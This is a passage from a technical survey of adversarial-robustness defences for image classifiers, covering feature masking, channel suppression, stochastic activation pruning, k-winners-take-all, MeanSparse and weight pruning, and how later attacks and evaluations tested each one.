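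Gao and colleagues also compared their masks with random masks of the same size, but they plotted the result without giving the numbers. This comparison matters because removing even randomly chosen features may spoil adversarial examples that an attacker tuned to the full network. Separate masks for each class did slightly worse than a single mask when few features were removed.

These results don't establish that the masked networks are robust. FGSM takes a single step, and the attack was weak, since the undefended network still classified 29.6% of images correctly. Multi-step attacks with similar budgets usually bring an ordinary network's accuracy close to zero. The paper also leaves unclear which network the attack targeted. Gao and colleagues write that they generated an adversarial version of every test image and tested them all "on each DNN model", which could mean that they made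 one set on the unmasked network and used it throughout. If so, part of the gain arises because the masked networks lack the features those images were designed to change. An attacker who knew the mask would compute new gradients and target the other 99% of the features.

### When removing a feature helps

A two-input linear classifier shows how a mask can work against a proper attack, and how it can backfire. The score is x₁ + 3x₂, and the correct label is positive. Treat x₁ and 3x₂ as two features that the final layer adds together. An attack that moves each input by ε changes the first feature by ε and the second by 3ε, so DeepCloak's procedure would mask the second. The l-infinity distances to the decision boundary come from the formula given earlier:

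| Input | Score | Distance | Score after masking | Distance after masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0.1) | 1.3 | 1.3 / 4 = 0.325 | 1 | 1 / 1 = 1 |
| (0.2, 0.5) | 1.7 | 1.7 / 4 = 0.425 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 1 = 0.2 |
| (−0.1, 0.5) | 1.4 | 1.4 / 4 = 0.35 | −0.1 | Already misclassified |

Masking the second feature triples the distance for the input (1, 0.1) but cuts it by more than half for (0.2, 0.5). This feature carries three quarters of the total weight, which makes it useful to the attacker. For (1, 0.1), it contributes only 0.3 of the 1.3 points of score, or 23%, so masking it removes little of the score. For (0.2, 0.5), it contributes 1.5 of 1.7, or 88%. As long as the label stays correct, masking a feature increases the distance exactly when the feature's share of the score is smaller than its share of the total absolute weight.

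For the last input, the masked feature was the only evidence for the correct label, so the classifier now misclassifies the clean image. DeepCloak applies the same mask to every image, and some images will always depend on the features it removes. More images will be affected if the features that attackers can easily change are also informative.

### Features that predict but do not hold up

They often are. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define this precisely for two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

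E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Suppose a feature averages 0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, and the attacker can shift it by 0.03. The feature is useful because y · f(x) averages 0.02, but an attack lowers that average to −0.01.

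With random noise of standard deviation 0.1, the sign of such a feature gives the right class only 58% of the time. But if a classifier adds up a thousand such features with independent noise, the total averages 20 with a standard deviation of about 3.2, and the classifier is almost never wrong. An attacker who can shift all thousand at once moves the average to −10, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. Training for clean accuracy alone therefore favours these features, even though they make the classifier easy to fool.

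Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks find useful features of this kind. They took a training image, altered it slightly so that an ordinary classifier gave it some other label, and stored it under that label. A picture of a dog, for example, might go into the new training set as a "cat". To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled, but a new network trained on it classified unaltered test images with good accuracy. The network could have learned about real cats only from the small perturbations in the dogs labelled "cat", so those perturbations must have contained features typical of cats.

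This explains why masking lowers clean accuracy. Features that are unnecessary to a person may still carry information about the label, and masking them takes that information away from the network. Wang and colleagues had noticed that an unnecessary feature may be correlated with the necessary ones, but their theorem does not depend on this. Removing every non-robust feature might not prevent all adversarial examples either. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit such features.

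### Learning what to suppress

DeepCloak removes features from a network that has already learned to rely on them. Later methods suppress features during adversarial training, so the rest of the network can adjust. Most of them choose which features to suppress separately for each image.

Madaan, Shin and Hwang proposed an early version in 2020. They call a feature's tendency to change under attack its "latent vulnerability", which is close to what DeepCloak adds up in v. They use Bayesian methods to learn which vulnerable features to prune, and train the network to make the remaining features less vulnerable.

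In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) studied whole channels, each of which is the feature map from one filter. They counted how often each of the 512 channels in the last feature layer of an 18-layer ResNet was active, meaning above 1% of the largest activation. In a normally trained network, adversarial images produced larger activations than clean ones and spread them more evenly across channels, often activating channels that clean images of the same class rarely use. Adversarial training largely removed the difference in size, but adversarial images still activated many of the roughly 150 channels that clean images used least often.

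Their method, CAS, attaches a small linear classifier to the layer. The classifier averages each channel over the image and learns a weight for every pair of channel and class. During training, the network multiplies each channel by its weight for the correct class before passing it on. At test time the correct class is unknown, so the network uses the class that the small classifier predicts. In *CIFS* (2021), Yan and colleagues similarly multiply each channel by a non-negative number that depends on its relevance to the prediction. They wanted to suppress channels that count against the correct class, which they observed adversarial training weakens but does not eliminate.

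Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, object that this throws information away, and cite Ilyas and colleagues for the point that non-robust features can be informative. Their module, FSR, tries to repair the vulnerable activations instead:

- A small network gives every activation in the feature map f a robustness score and converts the scores into a mask m, with values near 1 for robust activations and near 0 for the rest.
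- The mask splits the map into a robust part, m · f, and a non-robust part, (1 − m) · f. During training, an extra classifier has to predict the correct label from the robust part and the most likely wrong label from the non-robust part, which teaches the mask where to divide them.
- A second small network computes a correction to the non-robust part, and the extra classifier has to predict the correct label from the corrected version.
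- The module adds the two parts together and passes the sum to the next layer.

Kim and colleagues use a mask with intermediate values because a mask of only 0s and 1s could cause gradient masking. They also fix the random numbers used to produce the mask at test time, so the attacker faces the same function on every run.

Other researchers have varied what gets rescaled. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) adjusts individual activations rather than whole channels. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) separates features by spatial frequency and corrects the high-frequency ones, which earlier defences had filtered out. These features hold fine detail, and attacks mainly disturb them. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies the same idea to classifiers that combine several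 views of one object.

### Gains under PGD and under AutoAttack

Bai and colleagues reported that CAS raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 46.5% to 48.9% under 20-step PGD, and from 84.3% to 86.8% on clean images. Their attack included the losses of both the small classifier and the main network, so it was at least partly adaptive. When they kept the small classifier but stopped it from rescaling the channels, accuracy under PGD dropped to 44.2%.

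Their other results look less convincing. They added CAS to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that uses both clean and adversarial images. This raised accuracy from 50.9% to 67.2% under a version of PGD that uses the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) loss, the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. But the same network's accuracy was only 65.2% under single-step FGSM and 56.0% under PGD with the usual loss. FGSM lowered accuracy more than the many-step C&W attack did, which is one of the symptoms of masked gradients listed earlier.

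Bai and colleagues attribute the high figure to larger margins, meaning a bigger lead for the winning class. But a network can have a larger margin without being harder to fool. Suppose two channels have CAS weights of (1, 0.2) for "cat" and (0.2, 1) for "dog", and the final layer uses the same weights. An image with channel averages of (1.0, 0.9) scores 1.18 for cat and 1.10 for dog, a lead of 0.08. The small classifier picks cat, so the network multiplies the channels by the cat weights to get (1.0, 0.18). The final scores are then about 1.04 and 0.38, a lead of 0.66. The lead is about eight times larger, but the boundary between cat and dog has not moved. If the attacker changes the averages to (0.9, 1.0), the small classifier picks dog, the network applies the dog weights, and dog wins by the same 0.66. Nobody has shown that this happens inside a trained CAS network, but it would fit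 the figures.

Two later groups retrained these methods and ran AutoAttack on them. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, CAS added 2.2 points under PGD but only 0.1 under AutoAttack, and CIFS gained 1.6 and lost 0.2. Their own FSR gained 4.3 and 2.3. The more recent comparison is by Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, who also include newer modules. These are their results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with ordinary adversarial training and a budget of 8/255:

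| Added module | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.0 | 49.1 | 44.3 |
| CAS (2021) | 82.5 | 50.0 | 43.4 |
| CIFS (2021) | 80.6 | 51.3 | 43.7 |
| FSR (2023) | 82.8 | 51.5 | 45.9 |
| EMFF (2025) | 81.8 | 51.0 | 45.8 |
| FTA2C (2026) | 82.4 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| A3 (2026) | 84.4 | 58.7 | 47.3 |

EMFF estimates the uncertainty of features at several layers and uses these estimates to refine the features. FTA2C extends FSR by aligning the features of clean and adversarial images. A3 is Gonçalves and colleagues' own module.

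Every module in the table improves accuracy under PGD, but CAS and CIFS reduced accuracy under AutoAttack in all 18 combinations of network, dataset and training method that Gonçalves and colleagues tried. This is strong evidence that the two methods' PGD gains came from weakening the attack. FSR improved on the baseline under AutoAttack in 14 of the 18 combinations.

The remaining gains are small. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 45% has a standard error of about half a point from sampling alone, and retraining adds more variation. For example, the two groups' AutoAttack figures for CAS differ by 0.8 points. FSR also helps less on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Kim and colleagues report that, with ordinary adversarial training, it raised CIFAR-100 accuracy under PGD from 24.4% to 25.3%. On a larger network, Gonçalves and colleagues found that it lowered AutoAttack accuracy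 on CIFAR-100 from 23.7% to 22.3%.

It is also unclear how much of FSR's benefit comes from identifying non-robust features. Its full gain under AutoAttack was 2.3 points. When Kim and colleagues removed the separation step and let the second network correct the whole feature map, the gain was still 1.4 points. When they kept the separation but discarded the non-robust part, which is the variant closest to DeepCloak, the gain over plain adversarial training was only 0.9 points. Much of the improvement seems to come from extra layers trained to predict the correct label. The number of added weights does not explain it alone, because FTA2C adds 10.7 million weights to a network of 11.2 million and does no better than FSR, which adds 1.3 million.

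A3 has the best AutoAttack result in the table and adds under 0.3 million weights. It learns a mask over the channels and calculates a factor f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁), where s₁ is the total size of all the activations and s₂ is the total for the masked channels. It multiplies the masked channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If the masked channels hold 50 units out of 100, f is about 0.85, so the masked channels shrink to 15% of their size and the others to 85%. During training, A3 also makes an amplified copy, which in this example multiplies the masked channels by 1.85 and the others by 1.15. It penalises the network whenever the attenuated version has a higher loss on the attacked image than the amplified copy has on the clean image.

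Gonçalves and colleagues also tested a trained A3 network with the module switched off. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 47.3% to 46.7%, still 2.4 points above the baseline, so most of the gain came from the extra training losses rather than from rescaling channels at test time. Accuracy under PGD fell by 7.1 points, from 58.7% to 51.6%, so most of the apparent benefit of rescaling disappears under the stronger AutoAttack.

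## Removing activations while the classifier runs

DeepCloak removes the same features from every image. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) instead proposed removing a new random set of activations each time the classifier runs. A defender can add stochastic activation pruning (SAP) to an ordinary or adversarially trained network without retraining it.

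Dhillon and colleagues motivate the method with game theory. They treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game in which the attacker picks a perturbation within the budget and the defender picks a version of the network. In many such games, a player who always makes the same move loses to an opponent who expects it, so the best strategy is to choose moves at random with fixed probabilities, as in rock paper scissors.

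As with the random ensembles described earlier, choosing a version at random helps little if an image that fools one version tends to fool the others. SAP's random versions are all pruned copies of a single network, so they may well share weaknesses. The game theory also doesn't specify which activations to drop or how often.

### Sampling and rescaling

SAP treats each layer as follows, where h₁, …, hₘ are the layer's activations:

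1. Give each activation a probability in proportion to its size: pⱼ = |hⱼ| / (|h₁| + … + |hₘ|).
2. Draw r activations with these probabilities, allowing repeats.
3. Set every activation that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each remaining activation by its chance of coming up at least once, which is 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ.

For a layer with activations (6, 3, 1) and two draws, this gives:

| Activation | Chance per draw | Chance of staying | Value if it stays |
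| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 | 6 / 0.84 = 7.14 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 | 3 / 0.51 = 5.88 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 | 1 / 0.19 = 5.26 |

The division keeps each activation's average at its original value. The first activation, for example, equals 7.14 in 84% of runs and 0 in the rest, which averages to 6. Single runs still vary a lot. If the next layer adds the three activations, it gets 10 without pruning. With SAP, it gets 7.14 when both draws land on the 6 and 13.03 when one lands on the 6 and the other on the 3, and each of these happens 36% of the time. To reduce this variation, Dhillon and colleagues average the classifier's output over several runs.

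SAP does less harm to a trained network than dropping activations with equal probability, because it mostly keeps the large ones. The number of draws sets the strength of the defence. Most of the tests used SAP-100, which makes as many draws as the layer has activations. In a wide layer where all activations are equal, SAP-100 removes about 37% of them, and it removes more if they are unequal. With equal activations, doubling the draws lowers the share removed to about 14%.

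### What the SAP tests measured

Dhillon and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet to 89.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their main attack was FGSM, with the gradient averaged over 100 random draws of SAP. They measured perturbations in pixel levels on the 0-to-255 scale, so the usual budget of 8/255 is 8 levels.

The most striking result came from adding SAP-100 to an adversarially trained network, which raised accuracy by 7.8 and 7.9 points at perturbations of 16 and 32 levels, while clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.1%. At small perturbations, the two networks did about equally well. However, the baseline was weak because only 20% of its training images were adversarial, and these had perturbations of 2 levels, so the gains appeared at 8 and 16 times the size it had trained on. The gains were also measured against an attack that took only a single step.

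Dhillon and colleagues ran an iterative attack as well, on SAP without adversarial training. It moved each pixel by one level per step, so it took only four steps at a perturbation of 4 levels. They computed the gradients in two ways, either through SAP itself, averaging ten draws per step, or through the original network without SAP. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Perturbation, in levels | Original network | SAP-100, gradients through SAP | SAP-100, gradients from the original network |
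| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 1 | 66.3 | 82.0 | 75.2 |
| 2 | 50.1 | 80.2 | 67.0 |
| 4 | 31.0 | 76.7 | 50.8 |

At 4 levels, an attacker who ignored the defence did 26 points more damage than one who differentiated through it. Dhillon and colleagues attribute this to the noise and computation involved in attacking SAP directly. Computing one gradient for 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight GPUs, so averaging 1,000 draws took about six hours. But an attack that does better with less information is one of the signs of masked gradients listed earlier.

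"Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense" also tests adding random noise to the weights or to the activations, and pruning weights at random. None of these methods matched stochastic activation pruning (SAP), and the paper calls the reason an open question.

### A flawed attack and its repair

Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP in 2018 by averaging the gradient over ten draws at every step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). They also had to stop the gradients from exploding, because SAP divides by each activation's probability of being kept, which is close to zero for small activations. The attack reduced accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, or about 8 levels. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs, accuracy at 0.031 was below 10%. They criticised the SAP paper for testing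 only single-step attacks, although the current version includes the iterative test above.

SAP had been considered broken for two years when *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reported that the attackers had tested a weakened copy of it. Dhillon, the SAP paper's first author, and Carlini, one of the attackers, wrote the correction together. Carlini, who wrote the copy and takes sole responsibility for the error, had left out the averaging over several runs. This made clean accuracy too low, so he had to double the number of draws to get back to the published 83%. As a result, the classifier pruned far less than SAP's designers intended.

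Dhillon and Carlini restored the original number of draws and averaged the output over 100 runs. The 2018 attack then failed. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it made the classifier give the chosen wrong label for fewer than half of the images at a budget of 0.031.

They next looked for signs of gradient masking and found one in the SAP paper, where adversarial examples made on the original network, without knowledge of SAP, produced the chosen wrong label 70% of the time. So they built a BPDA attack that applies SAP on the forward pass but not the backward pass. It reduced accuracy to 0.1% (± 0.05 percentage points).

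So the 2018 conclusion about SAP on an ordinary network was right, even though the experiment behind it was wrong. Random pruning had barely changed which images were adversarial, and had mainly made them harder to find using gradients computed through SAP. The erratum doesn't test SAP combined with adversarial training, so the evidence for the gains of 7.8 and 7.9 points still comes from a one-step attack.

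Dhillon and Carlini add that the attackers should have noticed the mistake when they needed a different number of draws, and that it was found only because both teams had released their code. They also warn against treating BPDA as a fix for every difficult gradient, since a carelessly chosen substitute often weakens an attack.

### Dropout at test time

Dropout is an older technique that zeroes random activations during training so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Defensive dropout, proposed in 2018, also zeroes activations at test time, possibly at a different rate. Unlike SAP, it gives large and small activations the same chance of staying.

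Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared SAP and defensive dropout under PGD at several budgets in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*. The share of attacks that failed, averaged over the budgets, was 29.2% for an undefended network, 29.4% with SAP, and between 29.6% and 32.6% with defensive dropout, depending on the dropout rate. They applied SAP between only two layers, so their version is weaker than the original. On CIFAR-10, defensive dropout raised the average share of failed attacks by about 0.8 points for each point of clean accuracy lost, whereas adversarial training raised it by about 7.4.

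Dhillon and colleagues also found that dropout added no robustness, whether they used it in training, at test time or both. They suspect that training with dropout makes a network produce similar outputs no matter which activations are missing. If so, an image that fools the network with one set of activations missing will probably fool it with another set missing.

Wang and colleagues offer a related explanation. Every random version under dropout comes from one underlying network, and an attacker can use that network as a substitute for all of them, as the repaired attack on SAP did. Wang and colleagues' own defence instead switches at random between separately trained parts, and 69.7% of PGD attacks failed against its largest version. They observe that defences with more variable gradients resisted PGD better. But variable gradients are also harder to estimate, so under plain PGD this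 pattern could reflect gradient masking as easily as robustness. However, they also tested their defence against attacks that allow for the randomness, and report that it still resisted them.

### Keeping only the largest activations

An attacker can average over a defence's random choices or leave them out of the gradient calculation. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) openly tried to mask gradients without randomness, asking whether a network's adversarial examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated".

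The k-winners-take-all function (k-WTA) replaces the ReLU throughout the network. It keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The designer sets k as a fixed fraction γ of the layer's size, so with γ = 0.1 and 1,000 values, the 100 largest remain. Xiao and colleagues select the k largest values across all of a layer's feature maps together, not within each map separately.

Suppose a layer has the values (5, 4.1, 4.0) and the next layer weights them by (1, 2, −3). With k = 2, the function keeps the two largest values, so the score is 5 + 8.2 = 13.2. The third value is zeroed, so the gradient with respect to it is zero and gives an attacker no reason to change it. But if it rises from 4.0 to 4.2, it displaces the second value, and the score drops to 5 − 12.6 = −7.6. With a ReLU, all three values would count, and the same change would lower the score from 1.2 to 0.6, as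 expected from the gradient.

Xiao and colleagues prove that such switches are common in a wide layer with random weights. In a wider layer, a smaller change to the image is enough to alter which values are largest. One switch in an early layer can also change which values are largest in all the layers after it. Unlike the linear pieces of a ReLU network, which join at the edges, the pieces of a k-WTA network have gaps between them, and each gradient holds only within its own small piece.

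Xiao and colleagues argue that such a network can still be trained using gradients, because switches are much rarer when the weights change than when the image changes. In a wide enough network, different training images use almost entirely different sets of activations, so a small weight update causes switches for only a few images, and these have little effect on the total loss.

On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.031, they compared an 18-layer ResNet with ReLUs to the same network with k-WTA and γ = 0.1. The robust accuracies are the lowest under any of five attacks:

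| Training | Activation function | Clean | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% |

They also argued that BPDA would fail. They knew of no smooth approximation of k-WTA, and even if one existed, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, and its errors would accumulate from layer to layer.

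Tramèr and colleagues defeated the defence without a stand-in. They first ran PGD for 400 steps, compared with 20 to 40 in the original tests. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the loss as they changed an image by up to 0.1%, and found that it stayed roughly constant between jumps.

The attack averaged gradients from many noisy copies of the image instead of relying on the gradient at a single point. Each gradient described only a small region around its copy, but the average gave the overall trend across the neighbourhood. Each step used 20,000 copies, made in pairs by adding random noise to the image for one copy and subtracting the same noise for the other. The noise had a standard deviation equal to the attack's budget of 8/255. After 100 steps, or two million gradients per image, accuracy was 0% for the ordinarily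 trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

Like thermometer encoding, k-WTA weakened the attack used in adversarial training, so the network was less robust than it would have been with ReLUs.

Xiao and colleagues had tested for masking by making adversarial examples on separately trained networks. These did less damage than their white-box attacks, which suggested that there was no masking. However, Tramèr and colleagues point out that such transferred attacks work well only when the two networks are very similar, and usually succeed less than half the time. For SAP, the original network is almost identical and lacks the obstruction, but a k-WTA network has no such counterpart because it learned its weights with k-WTA in place.

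Tramèr and colleagues also suggested attacking k-WTA with queries alone, but *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that they didn't test this experimentally. The Square Attack result given earlier supports their suggestion.

### Flattening small changes

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) try to make an already robust network slightly more robust. They argue that adversarial training shrinks non-robust features without eliminating them, and that some remain as small variations around each channel's average. Values near the average are common, and in information theory common values carry little information. So they expect removing these variations to hinder an attacker more than it hinders the classifier.

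MeanSparse makes one pass over the training set to find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel. It then inserts this rule before each activation function:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and otherwise a

The network's weights don't change. The designer tries several values of a single number α, which applies to the whole network, and chooses one that gives high accuracy under attack with little loss of clean accuracy. With α = 0.25, the rule flattens about a fifth of the values in a normally distributed channel.

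Amini and colleagues applied MeanSparse to networks at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard at the time, and AutoAttack accuracy rose in each case. The last two datasets below are CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes:

| Dataset and norm | AutoAttack, before | AutoAttack, after | Clean, before | Clean, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 73.71% | 75.28% | 93.68% | 93.63% |
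| CIFAR-10, l2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 95.54% | 95.49% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 42.67% | 44.78% | 75.22% | 75.17% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 59.56% | 62.12% | 78.92% | 78.86% |

Differences between training runs can't explain these gains, because removing activations leaves the weights unchanged. The pass over CIFAR-10 takes less than two minutes on one GPU, so the defence needs very little compute.

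Gradient masking could explain at least part of the gain. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and α is 0.25. If an attacker raises a value from 2.0 to 2.2, the rule blocks the change by resetting the value to 2.0, but it leaves a value raised to 2.3 unchanged. Between 1.75 and 2.25 the output is constant, so its gradient is zero and gives PGD no information that a slightly larger change would get through. The rounding defence described earlier also blocked small changes and produced zero gradients.

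Amini and colleagues acknowledge the masking and say it can explain the improvement against white-box attacks. They ran two tests to find out whether that was the whole story, using an adversarially trained 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. One test used Square Attack. The other was an adaptive version of PGD that penalises changes to any value that the rule flattens on the clean image, which steers the attack towards features that MeanSparse leaves alone. These are the accuracies at 8/255, in percent, with the lower of two variants for the adaptive attack:

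| α | Clean | Auto-PGD | Square | PGD, 50 steps | Adaptive PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No MeanSparse | 84.6 | 49.1 | 57.4 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| 0.20 | 84.3 | 50.4 | 60.3 | 53.9 | 53.6 |
| 0.35 | 83.5 | 51.4 | 61.5 | 55.5 | 55.3 |

The Square Attack result is the better evidence that MeanSparse does more than mask gradients, because the attack uses no gradients and the gain is larger than under Auto-PGD. However, Square Attack is the weakest attack in every row, and its random search may also slow down when the network ignores small changes to its features.

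The adaptive attack is less informative. It is barely stronger than ordinary PGD, and it leaves accuracy about three to four points higher than Auto-PGD does, even though Auto-PGD is not designed for MeanSparse. The penalty also discourages the attacker from pushing flattened values past the threshold, which is one way to bypass the defence.

One result in the paper looks like a sign of masking. On ImageNet, the best network was slightly less accurate under 50-step PGD (61.78%) than under AutoAttack (62.12%), which should be the stronger test. But the paper also lists 61.78% for a second network in the same comparison, so the PGD number may be a copying error.

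MeanSparse doesn't hide gradients as thoroughly as k-WTA. Amini and colleagues added it to an ordinarily trained network, with α = 0.35, and attacked the network with Auto-PGD. It raised accuracy from 49.1% to 56.4% at 1/255, but accuracy was close to zero by 4/255 and fell to 0.01% at 8/255. They recommend MeanSparse only for networks that have had adversarial training.

The experiments also give little reason to flatten values around the mean in particular. Flattening them around zero made robust accuracy rise faster as α increased, but clean accuracy also fell faster. Most of the difference disappears between settings with similar clean accuracy. At about 84.3% clean accuracy, robust accuracy under Auto-PGD is 50.3% with zero as the centre and 50.4% with the mean. At about 83.5%, the figures are 51.6% and 51.4%. The benefit seems to come from ignoring small changes in general.

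BPDA would test the masking more directly if it replaced MeanSparse with the identity on the backward pass, because the attacker could then see which values are worth pushing past the threshold. The identity is a close approximation, since MeanSparse never moves a value by more than ασ. Amini and colleagues don't report this attack, so it is unclear how much of the 1.57-point gain on CIFAR-10 would survive it.

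## Pruning weights and filters

The defences in the last section change which activations get through a layer and leave its weights in place. Weight pruning permanently removes connections, and engineers have used it since the late 1980s to shrink networks. Researchers have made two claims about its effect on robustness. The first is that pruning makes an ordinary network more robust, which would make it a defence in its own right. The second is that an adversarially trained network can lose most of its weights and stay robust, which would make an existing defence require less compute to run. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger.

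### Pruning an ordinary network

In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, Jordao and Pedrini attribute adversarial examples to networks having far more capacity than they need. They score every filter in a trained network for importance, remove the lowest-scoring 10%, and fine-tune the remaining filters on clean images. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning lasts 200 epochs (passes through the training set). They use adversarial images only for testing.

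On a 56-layer ResNet, filter pruning raised accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 from 21.6% to 25.3% and clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Removing whole layers raised accuracy under FGSM by 3.2 points, but removing both filters and layers raised it by only 0.4. With filter pruning, the lightweight network MobileNetV2 gained 0.6 points and VGG16 lost 2.2.

The choice of filters to prune seems to matter little. Five ways of scoring them gave gains between 3.0 and 4.3 points on the ResNet. Jordao and Pedrini also removed filters one at a time, without retraining. For about 80% of the filters, this raised accuracy under FGSM and lowered clean accuracy by no more than one point. If removing almost any filter helps, the gains probably don't come from removing the specific filters that attackers exploit. Training the pruned architecture from random initial weights gained 3.6 or 1.6 points, depending on the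 number of epochs, so the length of training alone can change the result by two points.

The larger gains, from attacks that use another network's gradients, don't show that pruning makes a network more robust either. Jordao and Pedrini tested the pruned ResNet on adversarial images made on the unpruned one, and the unpruned ResNet on images made on the pruned one. Accuracy was about 33% in one direction and 34% in the other. Since the two networks did about equally well, the gain comes from the mismatch between them.

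Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Pruning* that testing with single-step FGSM may be unreliable. This objection is as serious here as it was for DeepCloak, because multi-step attacks usually reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to nearly zero. Pruning that raises accuracy from 21.6% to 25.3% under a one-step attack could still leave it at zero under a twenty-step attack.

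### Is a sparse network smoother?

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) give a theoretical reason to expect sparsity to bring some robustness benefit in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*. For a linear classifier, the l-infinity distance from an input to the decision boundary grows as the sum of the absolute weights shrinks, and sparse weights tend to have a small sum. The researchers find no such advantage in the l2 norm.

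For a deep network, they start from a known guarantee. Take the gap between the winning score and another class's score, and let L be the fastest rate at which that gap can change as the image moves (its local Lipschitz constant). No perturbation smaller than

gap / L

can make the other class win. Guo and colleagues prove that if each weight has some chance of being zero, an upper bound on the average L falls as that chance rises.

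This result is weaker than it sounds because the bound concerns only L, and pruning also changes the gap. For example, halving every weight in the last layer halves both L and the gap, so the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before. The theorem also assumes random pruning, whereas real methods choose which weights to remove.

They repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained the network. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, robustness rose with sparsity up to a threshold and then fell. The l-infinity tests used FGSM and a randomised version of it, so the earlier objection applies. The l2 tests are better because they used DeepFool and the C&W attack, which take many steps.

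Past the threshold, robustness can fall sharply while clean accuracy stays high. Guo and colleagues tested two small, heavily compressed MNIST networks from an earlier paper on pruning. At 98.2% sparsity, LeNet-300-100 classified 38.2% of images correctly under FGSM, compared with 26.6% for the dense version, but the average l2 perturbation that DeepFool needed fell from 1.39 to 1.11. For LeNet-5, at 99.1% sparsity, accuracy under FGSM fell from 78.9% to 67.9% and the l2 perturbation from 2.72 to 1.74. They also cite two 2018 papers that reached opposite conclusions about whether pruning helps.

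*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) describes a pruning method for making classifiers trained on one kind of image, such as photographs, work on unfamiliar kinds, such as sketches. With 80% of its weights removed, the network beat its dense (unpruned) counterpart under FGSM and PGD attacks at nearly every attack strength on two datasets. The advantage was larger under PGD, which is a better test than FGSM, but it peaked at moderate attack strengths and shrank at the highest, where both networks did about equally badly.

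Regularisation may not explain why pruning helps. Jordao and Pedrini think pruning acts as regularisation, which stops a network from fitting accidents of its training set. But Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features are also useful on new test images. Since these features are not accidents of the training set, a method that only reduces overfitting would not necessarily remove them.

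### Searching for a mask

Adversarial pruning starts from the other claim. It aims for a sparse network that keeps as much as possible of the robustness that adversarial training provides. If θ stands for the weights and m for a mask of ones and zeros, one per weight, the goal is

min over m, with at most k ones, of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ · m, x + δ, y) ]

The product θ · m sets a weight to zero wherever its mask entry is zero. The inner maximum is the attack, as in adversarial training, and is computed on the pruned network for each mask. Ordinary pruning uses the same formula without the inner maximum, so it can remove a weight that has little effect on clean images but may help position the decision boundary to resist an attack.

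Nobody can try every mask. There are already about 17 trillion ways to keep 10 weights out of 100, and an 18-layer ResNet has 11 million. Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 methods that get round this, and sort them by when they prune:

- After training (15 methods). The designer trains a dense network adversarially, prunes it, and fine-tunes the remaining weights with more adversarial training.
- Before training (6 methods). The designer trains a dense network briefly to find a promising mask, usually resets the surviving weights to their initial random values, and then trains the sparse network properly. This follows the "lottery ticket hypothesis", that a large random network contains small subnetworks which would do as well if trained alone.
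- During training (5 methods). The network trains once. As it trains, it drops some weights and restores others, which keeps the sparsity constant.

According to *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), earlier researchers found lottery tickets with up to about 96% of the weights removed that beat the original network under attack, and others found tickets that beat the dense network without any training of the weights.

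### HYDRA and HARP

The simplest way to prune is to remove the smallest weights, on the assumption that they matter least. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) let the adversarial loss decide instead. They give every weight a score, freeze the weights, and train the scores:

1. Keep the k weights whose scores are largest in size and mask the rest.
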